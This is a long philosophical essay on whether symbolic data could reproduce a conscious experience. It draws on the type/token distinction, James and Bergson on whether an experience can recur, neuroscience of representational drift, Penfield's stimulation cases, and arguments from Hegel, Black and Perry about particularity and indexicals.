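# Whether Conscious Experience Can Be Reproduced in Symbolic Data

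## Types, tokens and data

A conscious experience is an episode that feels some way to the person who has it, such as a headache, the taste of coffee or the sight of a blue wall. Philosophers call the way it feels its phenomenal character. Symbolic data is an arrangement of symbols, such as the ones and zeros in a computer file or the letters of a text. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether data could ever reproduce an experience. Much of the disagreement is about brains and machines, but part of it is about a more abstract difference between experiences and data. An experience seems to happen once, to one person, while a file can exist in a million equally good copies. Some writers infer from this that no data could reproduce an experience. Others answer that the pattern is what matters in an experience, and that patterns can repeat. Understanding either side requires a few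 distinctions, most of which are not specific to the mind.

### Counting words and counting pains

Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* starts from a note to a child that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count types, the words themselves, and four if we count tokens, the individual inscriptions on the paper, since "homework" occurs three times. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced the terms in 1906 with a similar example: a page of print holds about twenty occurrences of "the", yet English has only one word "the". Peirce described a token as a "Single event which happens once", or a single object in one place at one instant. The type is the form that the twenty inscriptions have in common, and is not itself on the page.

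The distinction also applies to mental states. A token experience is one experience that one subject has at one time. A type of experience is a kind to which that token belongs and other tokens could belong. The sentence "Pain is common after surgery" is about a type, because no individual pain is common. The ache that one patient feels at four o'clock on a Tuesday is a token. Everyday speech does not separate the two. Two friends who say they had "the same experience" on a roller coaster mean that their experiences were of the same type, not that they shared a single token.

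### Particulars and sameness

A token experience is a particular, something that exists or happens once. Philosophers contrast particulars with universals, the properties or patterns that many things can have, such as redness or being a headache. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) distinguishes particulars, which exist or occur, from universals, which recur. When people say that the sun rises every morning, they are usually taken to mean that a type of event recurs and that each sunrise is a token of it. A few philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm, instead take such statements literally, as describing one event that recurs, and treat events as something closer to properties.

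Another distinction is between abstract and concrete things. Standard examples of abstract things are numbers and pure sets, and standard examples of concrete things are rocks, trees and people. Roughly, abstract things have no location and cause nothing, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* (2001), there is no agreed account of how to draw the distinction. Philosophers usually count types as abstract and word tokens as concrete, but it is controversial whether mental states, including experiences, are concrete. Liebesman makes the more cautious claim that token mental states at least seem to be particulars, which is all the argument below requires.

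"The same" has two senses. Numerical identity is being one and the same thing. Qualitative identity is being alike or, in its strict form, exactly alike. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity*, two poodles resemble each other more than either resembles a Great Dane. However alike the poodles are, they are still two dogs. Numerical identity obeys Leibniz's Law: if x is y, then everything true of x is true of y. Philosophers mostly use the law to show that x and y are two things, by finding something true of x and false of y. The converse principle, that things with all the same qualities must be one thing, is open to dispute. Max Black described a universe containing only two indistinguishable spheres, and philosophers still argue about whether such a universe is possible.

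### When two files are the same data

Perfect copying is possible because a digital system admits only a fixed set of symbols. A disk drive reads each magnetised spot as either a one or a zero, so small physical differences between spots don't affect the data. Two copies of a file may carry different timestamps, but the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in an interview with Glaudemans, Jonker and Smit (2017), treats the timestamp as added information about the file and the files themselves as interchangeable. Archivists test whether files are identical by comparing their checksums, short strings of characters that a program computes from the bits. Cropping a photograph by even a single pixel should produce a completely different checksum, as the Library of Congress (2013) explained.

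*The is of the Digital Object and the is of the Artifact* (2012), an earlier essay from the same institution, the Library of Congress, compares Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* with the Mona Lisa. A text with the right words in the right order is *Frankenstein* itself, whereas an image of the Mona Lisa is a picture of a painting that hangs in the Louvre. The essay groups digital objects with the novel, then imagines a machine that computes a checksum for a person. The checksum would change from one day to the next, because a cup of coffee or an hour's exercise changes the body. A rare book's checksum would change too, because the water content of its pages varies daily. Physical copies of a file also differ in such ways, but these differences don't change the data.

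People also use "same data" more loosely. Sacchi, Wickett and Renear, in *Will Formal Preservation Models Require Relative Identity?*, discuss a United States government dataset that the public can download as a spreadsheet, as XML and in several other formats. The files differ bit for bit, but each presumably encodes the same data. Sacchi and colleagues prefer to treat the data as one abstract thing, distinct from every document that encodes it. They also consider making sameness relative to a category, so that two items are the same data but different documents. On the third analysis, the two items are equivalent for some purpose but not identical in any sense.

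In the strict sense, which is the one that matters for the argument about experience, a data structure is an arrangement of symbols defined by its form alone, so every exact copy is the same data. Renear, Dubin and Wickett (2008) point out in *When Digital Objects Change* that a string of bits, as a mathematical object, cannot gain or lose parts, so somebody who edits a file has strictly speaking replaced one string with another. Defining data by form also leaves out meaning. The string "car" can be an English noun in one note and the French word for "because" in another, but it is the same data in both. In this sense data is a type, and the files on particular disks are its tokens.

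### The argument from particularity

The case against reproducing experience in data amounts to placing experiences with the Mona Lisa. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Every experience happens once.
2. Data is the same in every copy, and nothing limits the number of copies.
3. What is repeatable cannot be, or capture, what happens once.
4. So no data reproduces an experience.

Williams (2024) makes a similar argument about computation, rather than data, in *Grounded Computation & Consciousness*. Williams holds that the felt qualities of an experience are tied to the system that has them: "I can never share your exact experiences without being you." Computations are abstractions, so they leave out the physical thing that implements them. Even two systems identical in substance and structure would have separate experiences, and no description that applies to both could capture that difference.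 Williams concludes that a full account of consciousness must mention the substrate, meaning what the system is made of, as well as the computation, but does not conclude that computational models are useless for studying consciousness.

Step 3 makes two claims, and Leibniz's Law supports only the first. Given steps 1 and 2, data cannot *be* a token experience, because data is repeatable and the token is not. Whether data can *capture* a token experience depends on what capturing involves. "Happens once" and "reproduces" are similarly loose, and each has at least four meanings.

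### What "particular" can mean

Calling an experience particular may mean that it is a single event. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim represented an event as [x, P, t], where object x has property P at time t. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of his account, [x, P, t] and [y, Q, t′] are the same event if and only if x = y, P = Q and t = t′. Bayne, in *Phenomenal Unity*, counts experiences in a similar way. Token experiences must differ in their subject, their time or their phenomenal properties. Someone who wakes with a headache, loses it by noon and gets another at bedtime has had two headache experiences, even if they felt exactly alike. Bayne admits that this way of counting is flexible. Michael Tye, whose view Bayne opposes, would count everything from waking to dreamless sleep as one experience.

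A much stronger claim is that the quality of an experience never recurs, so no later experience is exactly like it. William James said something similar about the stream of thought. This claim needs its own support, because the morning and bedtime headaches are two events whether or not they felt exactly the same. It is also easy to confuse with a weaker claim, held by some metaphysicians, that the redness of one apple is a different thing from the redness of the next, even when the two match perfectly. On the weaker claim, every instance of a quality is unrepeatable, but two instances can still be exactly alike, which the stronger claim denies.

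Sometimes the point is that an experience belongs to one subject. When two people in a concert hall hear the same trumpet at the same moment, there are two experiences of it. Williams's remark about sharing expresses this point. It too is compatible with the experiences being exactly alike.

Finally, an experience may be of one particular object. A person looking at a cup sees that cup and not its twin from the same factory, even if nobody would notice a swap. Some philosophers of perception conclude that the cup itself is part of the experience. If they are right, recreating the experience would require that cup as well as everything inside the viewer's head.

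### What "reproduce" can mean

At minimum, someone could use data to describe the bedtime headache, either in a diary entry or in a complete record of the sufferer's nerve cells. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, define a relation of this sort, which they call external simulation. A climate model simulates a storm because people interpret its variables as pressure, temperature and wind. Nobody expects a description to reproduce what it describes, so the argument from particularity threatens description only if describing an experience has to include conveying it. Williams thinks descriptions do fall short of conveying experience. No description would let a reader blind from birth imagine a shade between cobalt and royal blue, though a sighted reader who knows both can imagine it.

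Storing the headache would mean keeping something that could later bring it back, as a recording preserves a concert. How the argument applies to storage depends on whether the headache brought back would be the original or another of the same type.

Producing another experience of the same type means bringing about a new token with the same phenomenal character, such as a second headache that feels exactly like the first. Steps 1 to 3 do not exclude this. Each "the" on a page is a token that occurs only once, but the same page can contain twenty such tokens. Excluding another experience of the same type requires a further premise. One such premise is that no quality ever recurs, which would leave each fully specific type of experience with a single token. Another is that phenomenal character depends on something that copying data does not reproduce. Williams's insistence on the substrate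 is a premise of this second kind, as is Lerchner's (2026) view that only what a machine is physically made of, and not the way it manipulates symbols, could ever make it conscious.

In the most demanding sense, reproducing a headache means bringing back that very token, numerically the same headache. The argument is strongest here. By Kim's condition, events that occur at different times are different events, so nothing that happens tomorrow can be last night's headache. This result isn't specific to data, since the sufferer's own brain cannot bring the token back either. Nor can a perfect physical replica, because it is a second object and its headache is therefore, by the same condition, a second event. To resist this conclusion, one would have to let events recur, as Chisholm did, or accept what Nick Bostrom calls Unification, the thesis that two identical brains share a single experience.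 Bostrom calls the opposing thesis, that they have two experiences, Duplication.

### Computational functionalism

Whether another experience of the same type can be produced matters most for computational functionalism, which holds that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. In Kanai and Ma's summary, a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever biological material fills that role, so different physical materials could in principle support the same consciousness. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, describe the view as popular among computer scientists but not universally accepted. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) defines it as the view that computational organization determines consciousness, but acknowledges that "computational organization" has no precise definition. Someone could accept the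 view and still deny that a digital machine can be conscious, if the required computation has to be analogue.

"Enough for consciousness" can also mean enough for some experience or other, or enough for an experience with a particular phenomenal character. Only a computation that is enough in the second sense could reproduce the bedtime headache as a type. Neither sense implies that a file on a disk feels anything. A computation is something a machine carries out, so the functionalist's candidate for consciousness is a run, which is one physical execution of a program at a particular place and time, not the program or a stored copy of it.

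## Whether an experience ever happens twice

One way to complete the argument from particularity is to claim that no experience is exactly like another. The American psychologist and philosopher William James defended this claim in 1890, and the French philosopher Henri Bergson gave a related argument based on memory in 1903. Both began with what people can notice in their own minds, but James also relied on claims about the brain, some of which researchers can now test.

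### James on the stream of thought

In *The Principles of Psychology*, James argued that when an experience seems to repeat, only its object is the same. He was answering the followers of John Locke, who thought that complex states of mind are built from simple ideas that go away and come back unchanged. Everyday experience seems to favour Locke, since the same piano key, struck with the same force, seems to make us hear in the same way each time. James's explanation was that we care about the note and not about our hearing of it, so when we hear the same note again, we assume that the hearing was the same too.

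James thought people's casual testimony that two sensations matched was almost worthless, because they routinely overlook large differences. Grass outside a window looks the same green in the sun and in the shade, yet a painter would have to make one part dark brown and another bright yellow to give the real effect. James also had indirect reasons to think that sensations differ. The eye is most sensitive when light first reaches it and dulls quickly. A note sounds different in a rising scale than in a falling one. Thunder that breaks a silence feels unlike thunder that follows more thunder, because the silence is still part of what we hear.

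James then turned to the brain. The argument has four steps:

1. Every sensation corresponds to some activity in the brain.
2. Every change in the brain, however small, brings a change of equal amount in feeling.
3. The brain never returns to exactly the same total state, because everything it undergoes leaves a trace.
4. So no feeling ever recurs exactly.

On step 3, James wrote that an all-knowing observer could read a person's whole history from the present state of the brain. A total state could therefore recur only if everything that happened in between had left no mark. But James allowed that "something like it may recur", and that our successive thoughts of one fact have a "resemblance of kind". His argument is therefore compatible with two tokens of a broad type, such as headache, and rules out only tokens that match in every respect.

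The argument depends mostly on step 2. If experience depends entirely on the brain, the same brain state always gives the same experience, so experience is a function of brain state, E = f(B). James also needs different brain states always to give different experiences, which would make f one-to-one. Many functions are not one-to-one. Rounding to the nearest whole number, for example, turns both 2.1 and 2.2 into 2. If f is similar, some experiences could recur exactly even in a brain that kept changing for a lifetime. James gave only thin support for step 2. He took the fact that weak stimuli to the nerves can add up to suggest that no changes in the brain are without effect on the brain, and that "presumably none are bare of psychological result".

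### Bergson on memory

Bergson reached a similar conclusion without relying on physiology. In *An Introduction to Metaphysics* (1903), he asks us to suppose that someone has the simplest possible sensation, and that it stays constant. The second moment still differs from the first because it contains a memory of the first. Only a consciousness without memory could have two identical moments. Bergson used the term "duration" for lived time, in which the past continues into the present. He had argued earlier, in *Time and Free Will* (1889), that the multiplicity of conscious states is wholly qualitative, unlike that of objects laid out in space. On this view, nobody can separate the second minute of a toothache from the memory of the first and find the same ache in both.

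Bergson's argument works only if the memory of the earlier moment changes how the later one feels. But a person has many memories that have no obvious effect on the taste of this morning's coffee. And if Monday's headache can be forgotten and leave no trace in experience, it can't make Wednesday's headache feel different. He therefore needs the past to leave a trace that is always felt, however faintly.

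Even if we grant this, the argument is limited because it compares only moments within one life. If another person had the same sensation and the same memories, the second moment of that person's sensation would also contain a memory of the first. Memory would make each moment differ from earlier ones in the same person's experience, but it would not rule out an identical moment in someone else's.

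### How much the brain changes

Step 3 of James's argument has held up well. Nerve cells respond differently even to repetitions of one stimulus within a single experiment, which neuroscientists call trial-to-trial variability. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) give some idea of its size in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*. They recorded from six mice walking round a figure-8 maze and compared each cell's activity along the maze on one lap with its average over the other laps. A perfect match would score 1, and the mean across 114,802 cells was 0.36. Many cells have little to do with location, which lowers the average, but even in the region with the most reliable cells, only about a third scored above 0.5.

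Over longer periods the response itself changes, even if variability of this kind is only noise around it. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) describes an experiment by Driscoll and colleagues in which cells in the parietal cortex of mice gradually shifted their preferred places along a T-shaped maze, although the mice had already learned the task almost perfectly. Researchers call this representational drift. According to *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025), it has also been reported in the hippocampus, in the olfactory, visual and auditory cortex, and in the motor cortex of macaques, while the animals' behaviour stayed stable.

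Peters and colleagues followed their mice for 47 days, over 13 or 14 sessions each. A microscope on a robotic headstage moved with the mouse and imaged a protein that glows when a cell is active. The researchers divided the maze into 36 positions and compared the activity of the whole population of cells at each position across sessions. Between neighbouring sessions the correlation averaged 0.47. Between the most distant sessions it was 0.12. The decline fitted an exponential curve,

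ρ(Δt) = A · exp(−Δt/τ),

where ρ is the correlation, Δt is the number of sessions between the two recordings, A is about 0.5 and τ is about 9.5 sessions. Sessions were on average three and a half days apart, so the similarity halved roughly every 23 days. Adding a permanent floor to the curve did not improve the fit, which suggests that the similarity would have kept falling towards chance.

Changes in behaviour explain little of this. When the researchers statistically removed the effects of the mice's position, speed, acceleration and force on the headstage, the decline was only slightly slower. However, the tracking software could match only about half the cells between any two sessions, and a wrong match would look like a change in the cell. The reward also moved from the left side of the maze to the right after the tenth session, so the task changed slightly. *Changes in perceptual sampling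 contribute to representational drift* points to another contributor, which is that animals do not take in a stimulus in the same way every time. Drift from that source is close to James's example of the grass, where the same object stimulates us differently at different times.

There is less evidence from people. In *Long-Term Variability in Visual Processing versus Perceptual Stability*, Paulsen, Masaracchia and colleagues (2026) scanned one woman on eight days spread over 161 days, and analysed the data from seven of those days. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. She saw the same 118 pictures each day, in more than 10,000 presentations in total. A statistical model could predict the day of a scan from her brain's response to a picture, most accurately about 240 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The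 same was true of three of four participants in another dataset, which covered between 29 and 72 days per person. Noise that differed between days could have contributed to the model's accuracy, and Paulsen and colleagues could not completely exclude this. However, in three of the people the effect was concentrated in a brief period after the picture appeared, which ordinary background noise would not produce.

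### What stays the same

Although the responses of individual cells drift, the relations between the population's responses can remain steady. Peters and colleagues compared the population's activity at each of the 36 positions with its activity at every other position, producing a 36-by-36 table of similarities for each session. Tables from different sessions correlated at 0.957 on average, and the correlation fell only from 0.973 to 0.939 over the full 47 days. When the researchers shuffled the position labels, the average was 0.21.

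A rotation would have this effect. Suppose that a list of numbers, x, records how active each cell is at one place in the maze, and y does the same for another place. If drift multiplies both lists by an orthogonal matrix Q, which means a rotation or a reflection, then

(Qx) · (Qy) = x · y.

The lengths of the lists and the angles between them stay the same even if every number changes. Peters and colleagues searched for the rotation or reflection that best aligned each pair of sessions. Alignment raised the average correlation between the activity in two sessions from 0.33 to 0.98. Choosing the best alignment is bound to improve the correlation somewhat, but shuffled data reached only 0.50.

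Paulsen and colleagues found something similar at a coarser level. They trained a classifier to tell from the brain response whether a picture showed an animal or an inanimate object. Its peak accuracy was 63.0 per cent when tested on the same day and 61.8 per cent when tested on a different day. Anything above 53.4 per cent counted as better than chance. Accuracy did not reliably fall as the gap between days grew. They also describe a functional MRI study by Roth and Merriam (2023) of the human primary visual cortex over a year. Models fitted to one session predicted later sessions less and less well, but the pattern of similarities between responses to different scenes remained stable.

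Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, show that the statistics of drift affect how easily the rest of the brain can cope with it. A downstream area that adapts can track drift more easily if it happens partly through abrupt jumps in small groups of cells than if every cell changes a little at a time. Recordings from the parietal and visual cortex of animals did not fit the steady, gradual drift of a Gaussian random walk.

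These results support step 3 but make step 2 harder to defend. James held that feeling changes by the same amount as the brain. Taken literally, and measuring change in the brain cell by cell, this would mean that a familiar corridor feels thoroughly different within a couple of months. If the relations between responses matter instead, as structuralists about experience hold, the feeling may hardly have changed. James never says which changes in the brain to count, or how to compare their size with the size of a change in feeling.

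The experiments can't settle this either, because none of them measured experience. The mice could not report anything, and Paulsen's participant had only to look at the pictures. The distinction between animals and objects could remain stable even if every dog looked slightly different to her from how it had looked six months earlier. Asking her would not help much. If James is right that people cannot judge whether two sensations far apart in time were exactly alike, her report that a dog looks just the same would be weak evidence that the experience recurred. The same weakness of memory also prevents introspection from establishing a very small difference. James noticed large differences in the grass and the thunder, and the step from those to a difference in every case depends on the argument about the brain.

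### Experiences replayed by electrical stimulation

If the brain stored a complete recording of past experience, an old experience might return despite all these changes. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed he had found such a recording. He operated in Montreal on patients with severe epilepsy, keeping them awake under local anaesthesia so they could describe what they felt when he stimulated the surface of the brain. The encyclopedia entry *Penfield, Wilder Graves* puts the number of these operations at 1,132. In 1934 he stimulated the temporal lobe of a 14-year-old girl, who cried out that a crowd of people was yelling at her. When he asked about it, she said she could hear her mother and brothers.

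A few later patients described whole scenes. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation, recounts that they saw and heard moments from their past as if they were there again. The scene stopped as soon as Penfield stopped the current and repeated when he resumed it. Penfield compared this to a film with a soundtrack and claimed that the brain keeps "a permanent record of the stream of consciousness". He and Phanor Perot published the collected cases in 1963 as *The Brain's Record of Auditory and Visual Experience*.

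Curot, Busigny and colleagues (2017) later reviewed eighty years of published cases, along with their own, in *Memory scrutinized through electrical brain stimulation*. Their database contains more than 370 episodes from more than 110 patients, a small total for such a long period. Most of the memories had little detail or context, and only a few were episodic, meaning memories of particular events. Curot and colleagues concluded that the cases do not support the idea that memory is highly stable and detailed.

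Brain stimulation can make some patients recall the same subject repeatedly. *Explaining How Brain Stimulation Can Evoke Memories* (Jacobs, Lega and Anderson) describes a man who reliably remembered his high school when one site in his left temporal lobe was stimulated, but returning to a subject is much less than reliving an event. *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (Sjöberg, 2022) discusses a trial by Deeb and colleagues in which 20 of 42 patients with Alzheimer's disease had flashbacks during stimulation. At seven volts, one patient had a vague memory of helping a man look for something on his property. At ten volts, the patient added that it had happened at night, around Halloween. The second account was more detailed, but nobody could compare it with the original evening.

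The same gap affects almost all of the case evidence. The psychologist Ulric Neisser objected in 1967 that Penfield had been too quick to infer that familiar experiences were remembered, that vivid ones were accurate, and that everything survives in memory because some trivial events do. Familiarity can mislead, and images on the edge of sleep can be as vivid as any memory. Neisser thought the experiences the patients described were comparable to dreams, which the mind puts together from pieces.

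Sjöberg's more specific hypothesis is that current near the auditory cortex produces a sound-like sensation, and that the patient, trying to make sense of it when a surgeon interested in memories asks what it was, concludes that it was a memory. In a controlled experiment by Fried and colleagues, which Sjöberg describes, stimulating the superior temporal gyrus while patients tried to recognise faces and lines made them more likely to "remember" ones they had not seen. This gives the hypothesis some support. Sjöberg doesn't claim to have proved it, and accepts that some of the flashbacks may be genuine memories.

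Although awake operations are now common, Curot, Roux and colleagues (2020), in *Awake Craniotomy and Memory Induction Through Electrical Stimulation*, also found no surgical reports of memories induced in this way other than Penfield's. They suspect changes in practice, including different anaesthetics, less time, shorter interviews and different current settings. If so, surgeons could still find the phenomenon today. Sjöberg gives more weight to the surgeon's expectations, and on that account the surgeon's questions may have produced part of it.

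Even an accurate replay would not repeat the whole of the original experience. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* (2020) quotes a patient who described being outside the gate of an old elementary school and, almost at the same moment, asked "are they probing my brain?" At a slightly higher voltage, the patient described floating near two white walls, in a place they had never visited, and then above the driveway of a former home. Curot, Servais and Barbeau, in *Intracranial electrical brain stimulation as an approach to studying the (dis)continuum*, mention the term "mental diplopia", or double vision of the mind, for such states. The patient's question, their surprise and their knowledge of being in hospital belong only to the new experience, as Bergson would have expected. This difference between the total experiences leaves open whether a part,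 such as the sound of a mother's voice, came back exactly as it was.

### From "never happens" to "cannot happen"

Even if James was right about every human being who has ever lived, and no two experiences have matched exactly, it would not follow that a match is impossible. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so a thorough shuffle almost certainly produces an order that no pack has ever been in. That order is a type with only one token so far, but anyone who writes it down can arrange a second pack to match.

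James called an unmodified brain a "physiological impossibility", which is stronger than saying that one has never occurred. But his reason is that a living brain accumulates traces, so the claim applies only to one brain at two different times. It doesn't rule out a second brain with the same traces being in the same state. The studies of drift don't test this possibility either, since they compare each animal or person with itself. Whether anyone could produce such a brain is a question for physics.

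James's claim that no experience is ever exactly repeated does not distinguish brains from data. If a reproduction must match the original exactly, then on his view today's experience of drinking coffee does not reproduce yesterday's, even in the same brain, so data would do no worse than the brain. If a close match is enough, his "resemblance of kind" allows experiences to recur all the time. To distinguish the two, one would need a reason why the brain can produce a close match and nothing built from data can.

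Introspection is also limited because any quality a person notices in an experience could belong to another experience too. This holds for the features James thought made each moment unique. Thunder that breaks a silence has a special quality, but many people have heard thunder break a silence. It holds even for the feeling that an experience is one's own. James imagined Peter and Paul waking in the same bed, each immediately connecting with his own past and never with the other's. Each recognises his own memories by what James called their "warmth and intimacy". Peter may use this warmth to tell which memories are his, but the quality itself is common to his experience and Paul's.

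## Whether a general description can single out one experience

If every quality of Peter's experience could also belong to Paul's, a list of those qualities might fit both experiences equally well. Any description in words or numbers seems to have this problem, because general terms such as "warm" apply to many things. Bergson concluded that symbols always leave out what is individual. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel had noticed the same generality about a century earlier, but concluded that there was nothing individual to leave out.

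### Bergson on symbols

Bergson distinguished two ways of knowing a thing. We can move around it and describe it from various positions, which he called analysis, or we can enter into it by a kind of sympathy, which he called intuition. Analysis expresses a new thing in terms of things we already know, so each term picks out something the new thing shares with others. A novelist can keep adding traits to a hero, but they give us only "what he has in common with others". A psychologist who studies an inclination leaves out the shade of feeling that distinguishes mine from yours.

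Combining general terms can produce a description that fits only one thing. "Mountain" applies to many things, but "the highest mountain on Earth" applies to one. Bergson compared concepts to circles drawn round a thing, each much too large, but large circles can overlap in a small area. He described intuition as reaching what is "unique" in an object "and consequently inexpressible", but a thing can be unique and still be expressible.

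Some of his examples make a different point. He wrote that all the photographs of a town would never be equivalent to the town we walk about in, which is true, but photographs of a brick aren't equivalent to the brick either. A visitor who has sketched Paris can use memory to fit the sketches together, but someone who has never been there can't form an impression of the city from them. Like Williams's example of the reader blind from birth, this one is about conveying an experience, and it would apply even if many cities were exactly like Paris.

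Bergson argued that we could not recover an unknown poem from its letters if someone had mixed them up at random, because letters are partial expressions of a poem and not parts of it. However, mixing the letters discards information about their order, which a text file preserves. We therefore learn little from this example about what we lose by using symbols.

Bergson did allow symbols a role. He thought that several dissimilar images could together lead people to the point where they would have the intuition themselves. If so, symbols can help bring about an experience that they do not contain.

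### Hegel on "this" and "now"

Hegel's *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), also translated as *Phenomenology of Spirit*, begins with sense-certainty, his term for the awareness of something simply as this thing, here and now, before we apply any concept to it. Hegel argued that sense-certainty is the poorest kind of knowledge, although it seems the richest because it leaves nothing out. In his view, all we can know from it about the thing is that it exists.

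Hegel proposed writing down "Now is night" at night. Writing down a truth should not make it false, but by noon the note is no longer true. Similarly, "here" is a tree until I turn round, and then it is a house. "I" does not single out one person, because everyone is an "I", and another "I" may be looking at the house while I look at the tree. Pointing does not solve the problem either. The moment I point to has passed by the time I have pointed to it, and a longer "now", such as today, contains many hours, which contain many minutes. Even the words "this bit of paper" fit every bit of paper. He concluded that what we cannot put into words is merely "meant", and has no truth of its own.

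If Hegel was right, the argument from particularity is much weaker. A headache's intensity, its throbbing and its place behind the left eye are all general features. Without such features, all that remains is that it is *this* headache, and "this" applies equally to every headache. Data that recorded all the general features would therefore omit nothing that has content.

Hegel's experiment with the sentence "Now is night" supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. The rule for using "now" is general, because the word refers to whatever time someone uses it. But a token of the sentence written at midnight is about that midnight, and if the writer adds the date and the town, the note is still true at noon. We can therefore speak about particular things, relying partly on the circumstances in which we use our words. Hegel's argument is more convincing as a claim about qualities, since calling something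 "this" does not add another quality to it.

### Two spheres and one description

Dates and towns are particulars, so a description that mentions them is no longer purely general. Philosophers call a property pure if it doesn't involve any particular object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* gives the example of being next to a tower, which is a pure property, while being next to the Eiffel Tower is not. We can then ask whether a description that includes all of a thing's pure properties, and no others, must fit only that thing.

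Black (1952), in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, used an imaginary dialogue to argue that a general description need not single out one thing. One speaker describes a universe containing only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile in diameter, with the same temperature and colour. The other speaker tries to find a difference between them. We could not call one of them "a", because nothing would determine which sphere the name belonged to, just as nobody can name a spider in a garden merely by deciding to. Each sphere is two miles from the other and not from itself, but that is equally true of both. They occupy different places, but in this universe the places differ only because different spheres occupy them.

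These attempts fail for a general reason. Imagine swapping the two spheres. The swap leaves every pure property and relation as it was. So for any description D that uses only general terms,

D is true of one sphere if and only if D is true of the other.

A general description can still give the number of spheres, as in "There are exactly two iron spheres, alike in every way and two miles apart." But no general description, however long, applies to one sphere and not the other.

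Black extends the example to more complicated worlds. In one, everything that happens on one side of a plane also happens on the other, so Napoleon loses the Battle of Waterloo twice. The second speaker objects that a mirror-image Napoleon would have his heart on the wrong side. Black therefore replaces the plane with a central point, although a half-turn about an axis works better, because a rotation keeps left and right as they were. In such a world, if one Napoleon has a headache after the battle, so does the other, and a general description of the whole universe would fit both headaches.

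Some philosophers deny that Black described two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ian Hacking's reply that we may be imagining one sphere at a distance from itself, and another reply that we may be imagining a single scattered object. Robert Adams defended Black's side with an example of two spheres that differ only by one degree in temperature. It seems that the hotter sphere could have been a degree cooler, and it would be strange if the two spheres then had to become one. Critics answer that this step lacks support, or that anyone who accepts it already accepts that exact duplicates are possible.

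The point about data holds however this dispute is resolved. A file about a headache would normally describe the headache and perhaps the brain, but not the rest of the universe. Any other headache that matched that description would fit the file too. In practice there may never be one, since even two newly made Pepsi cans, another of the encyclopedia's examples, might differ by an atom. But then the file fits only one headache because no other match happens to exist, and nothing in the file guarantees that.

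### Thisness

If the two Napoleons' headaches have all the same qualities, one answer is that they may still differ in their haecceity, or "thisness", an idea introduced by the medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus. A haecceity makes something the particular thing it is without affecting what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Haecceity* contrasts it with a "whatness". Being Napoleon, for example, is a property that Napoleon has if he exists and that nothing else could have. Ingram (2018), in *Haecceity and thisness*, notes that some philosophers use thisness to distinguish events as well as objects. Experiences are events, so on this view a headache could have a thisness.

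The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haecceitism* (2015) describes a history of the world that matches the actual one in every quality, but in which you never exist. A person called Double lives in your place, with all your physical and mental qualities. Haecceitists think the world could have differed in this way. Anti-haecceitists disagree, because they think any difference in which individuals exist requires some difference in qualities.

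Neither view gives much support to the argument from particularity. If anti-haecceitists are right, a complete general description of the world leaves out no facts. If haecceitists are right, it leaves out the fact that you exist rather than Double. But Double's coffee tastes exactly as yours does, because its taste is one of the qualities you share, so the missing fact makes no difference to how anything feels. Haecceitists can also attribute a haecceity to every pebble, so missing facts of this kind would not be unique to minds.

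### What "I" and "now" add

Someone might still reply that the missing fact matters a great deal to the person concerned. *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry 1979) gives the best-known examples. An indexical is a word such as "I", "now" or "here", whose reference depends on who uses it, when and where. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

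No description of Perry seems able to replace "I" in explaining why he stopped. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain his behaviour only if he also believed that he was John Perry, which brings back the indexical. The same is true of "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi". And if he had shaved and gone to a different store, and forgotten both, that description would not fit him, although "I am making a mess" would still be true. In another of Perry's examples, two lost campers believe every sentence in the same guidebook but disagree about where they are.

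Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, described an extreme case in which two gods know every general and particular truth about their world, including that one god lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is. Some philosophers think such cases raise no special problem. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in a passage quoted in *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, called the entire topic "an illusion". On a related sceptical view, Perry's case is like that of someone who doesn't realise that two names belong to one person. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information alone can't resolve the indexical cases. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, also still holds that some indexicals are essential.

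Even if Perry is right, indexicals do not reveal a hidden quality of experience, because another shopper with a torn sack could have the same thought, "I am making a mess", and stop for the same reason. Perry's case shows that he lacked a way to locate himself among the things he already knew about. Similarly, a park map, however detailed, doesn't show walkers where they are unless it has a "you are here" dot, and that dot would be wrong on an exact copy of the map posted on another path.

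Data can therefore completely describe a kind of experience without settling which particular experience of that kind it describes. People can add a name and a date to a record, but these pick out a particular person and day because of how people have used them, not because of their form alone. In the world with two Napoleons, both men could write "Napoleon had a headache after Waterloo" in their diaries. The two entries would be the same data, but each would be about its own writer's headache.

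The same is true of any concrete object. A complete specification of a chair does not single out one particular chair, but a carpenter can still use it to make a chair.

### Whose experience it is

Unlike a chair, a headache may depend on its owner for its identity. Peter Strawson held in *Individuals* (1959) that the identity of a particular experience depends on the identity of the person who has it. On this view, nobody can first pick out a headache and then discover whose it is. Two people can have matching headaches, but neither headache could have belonged to the other person.

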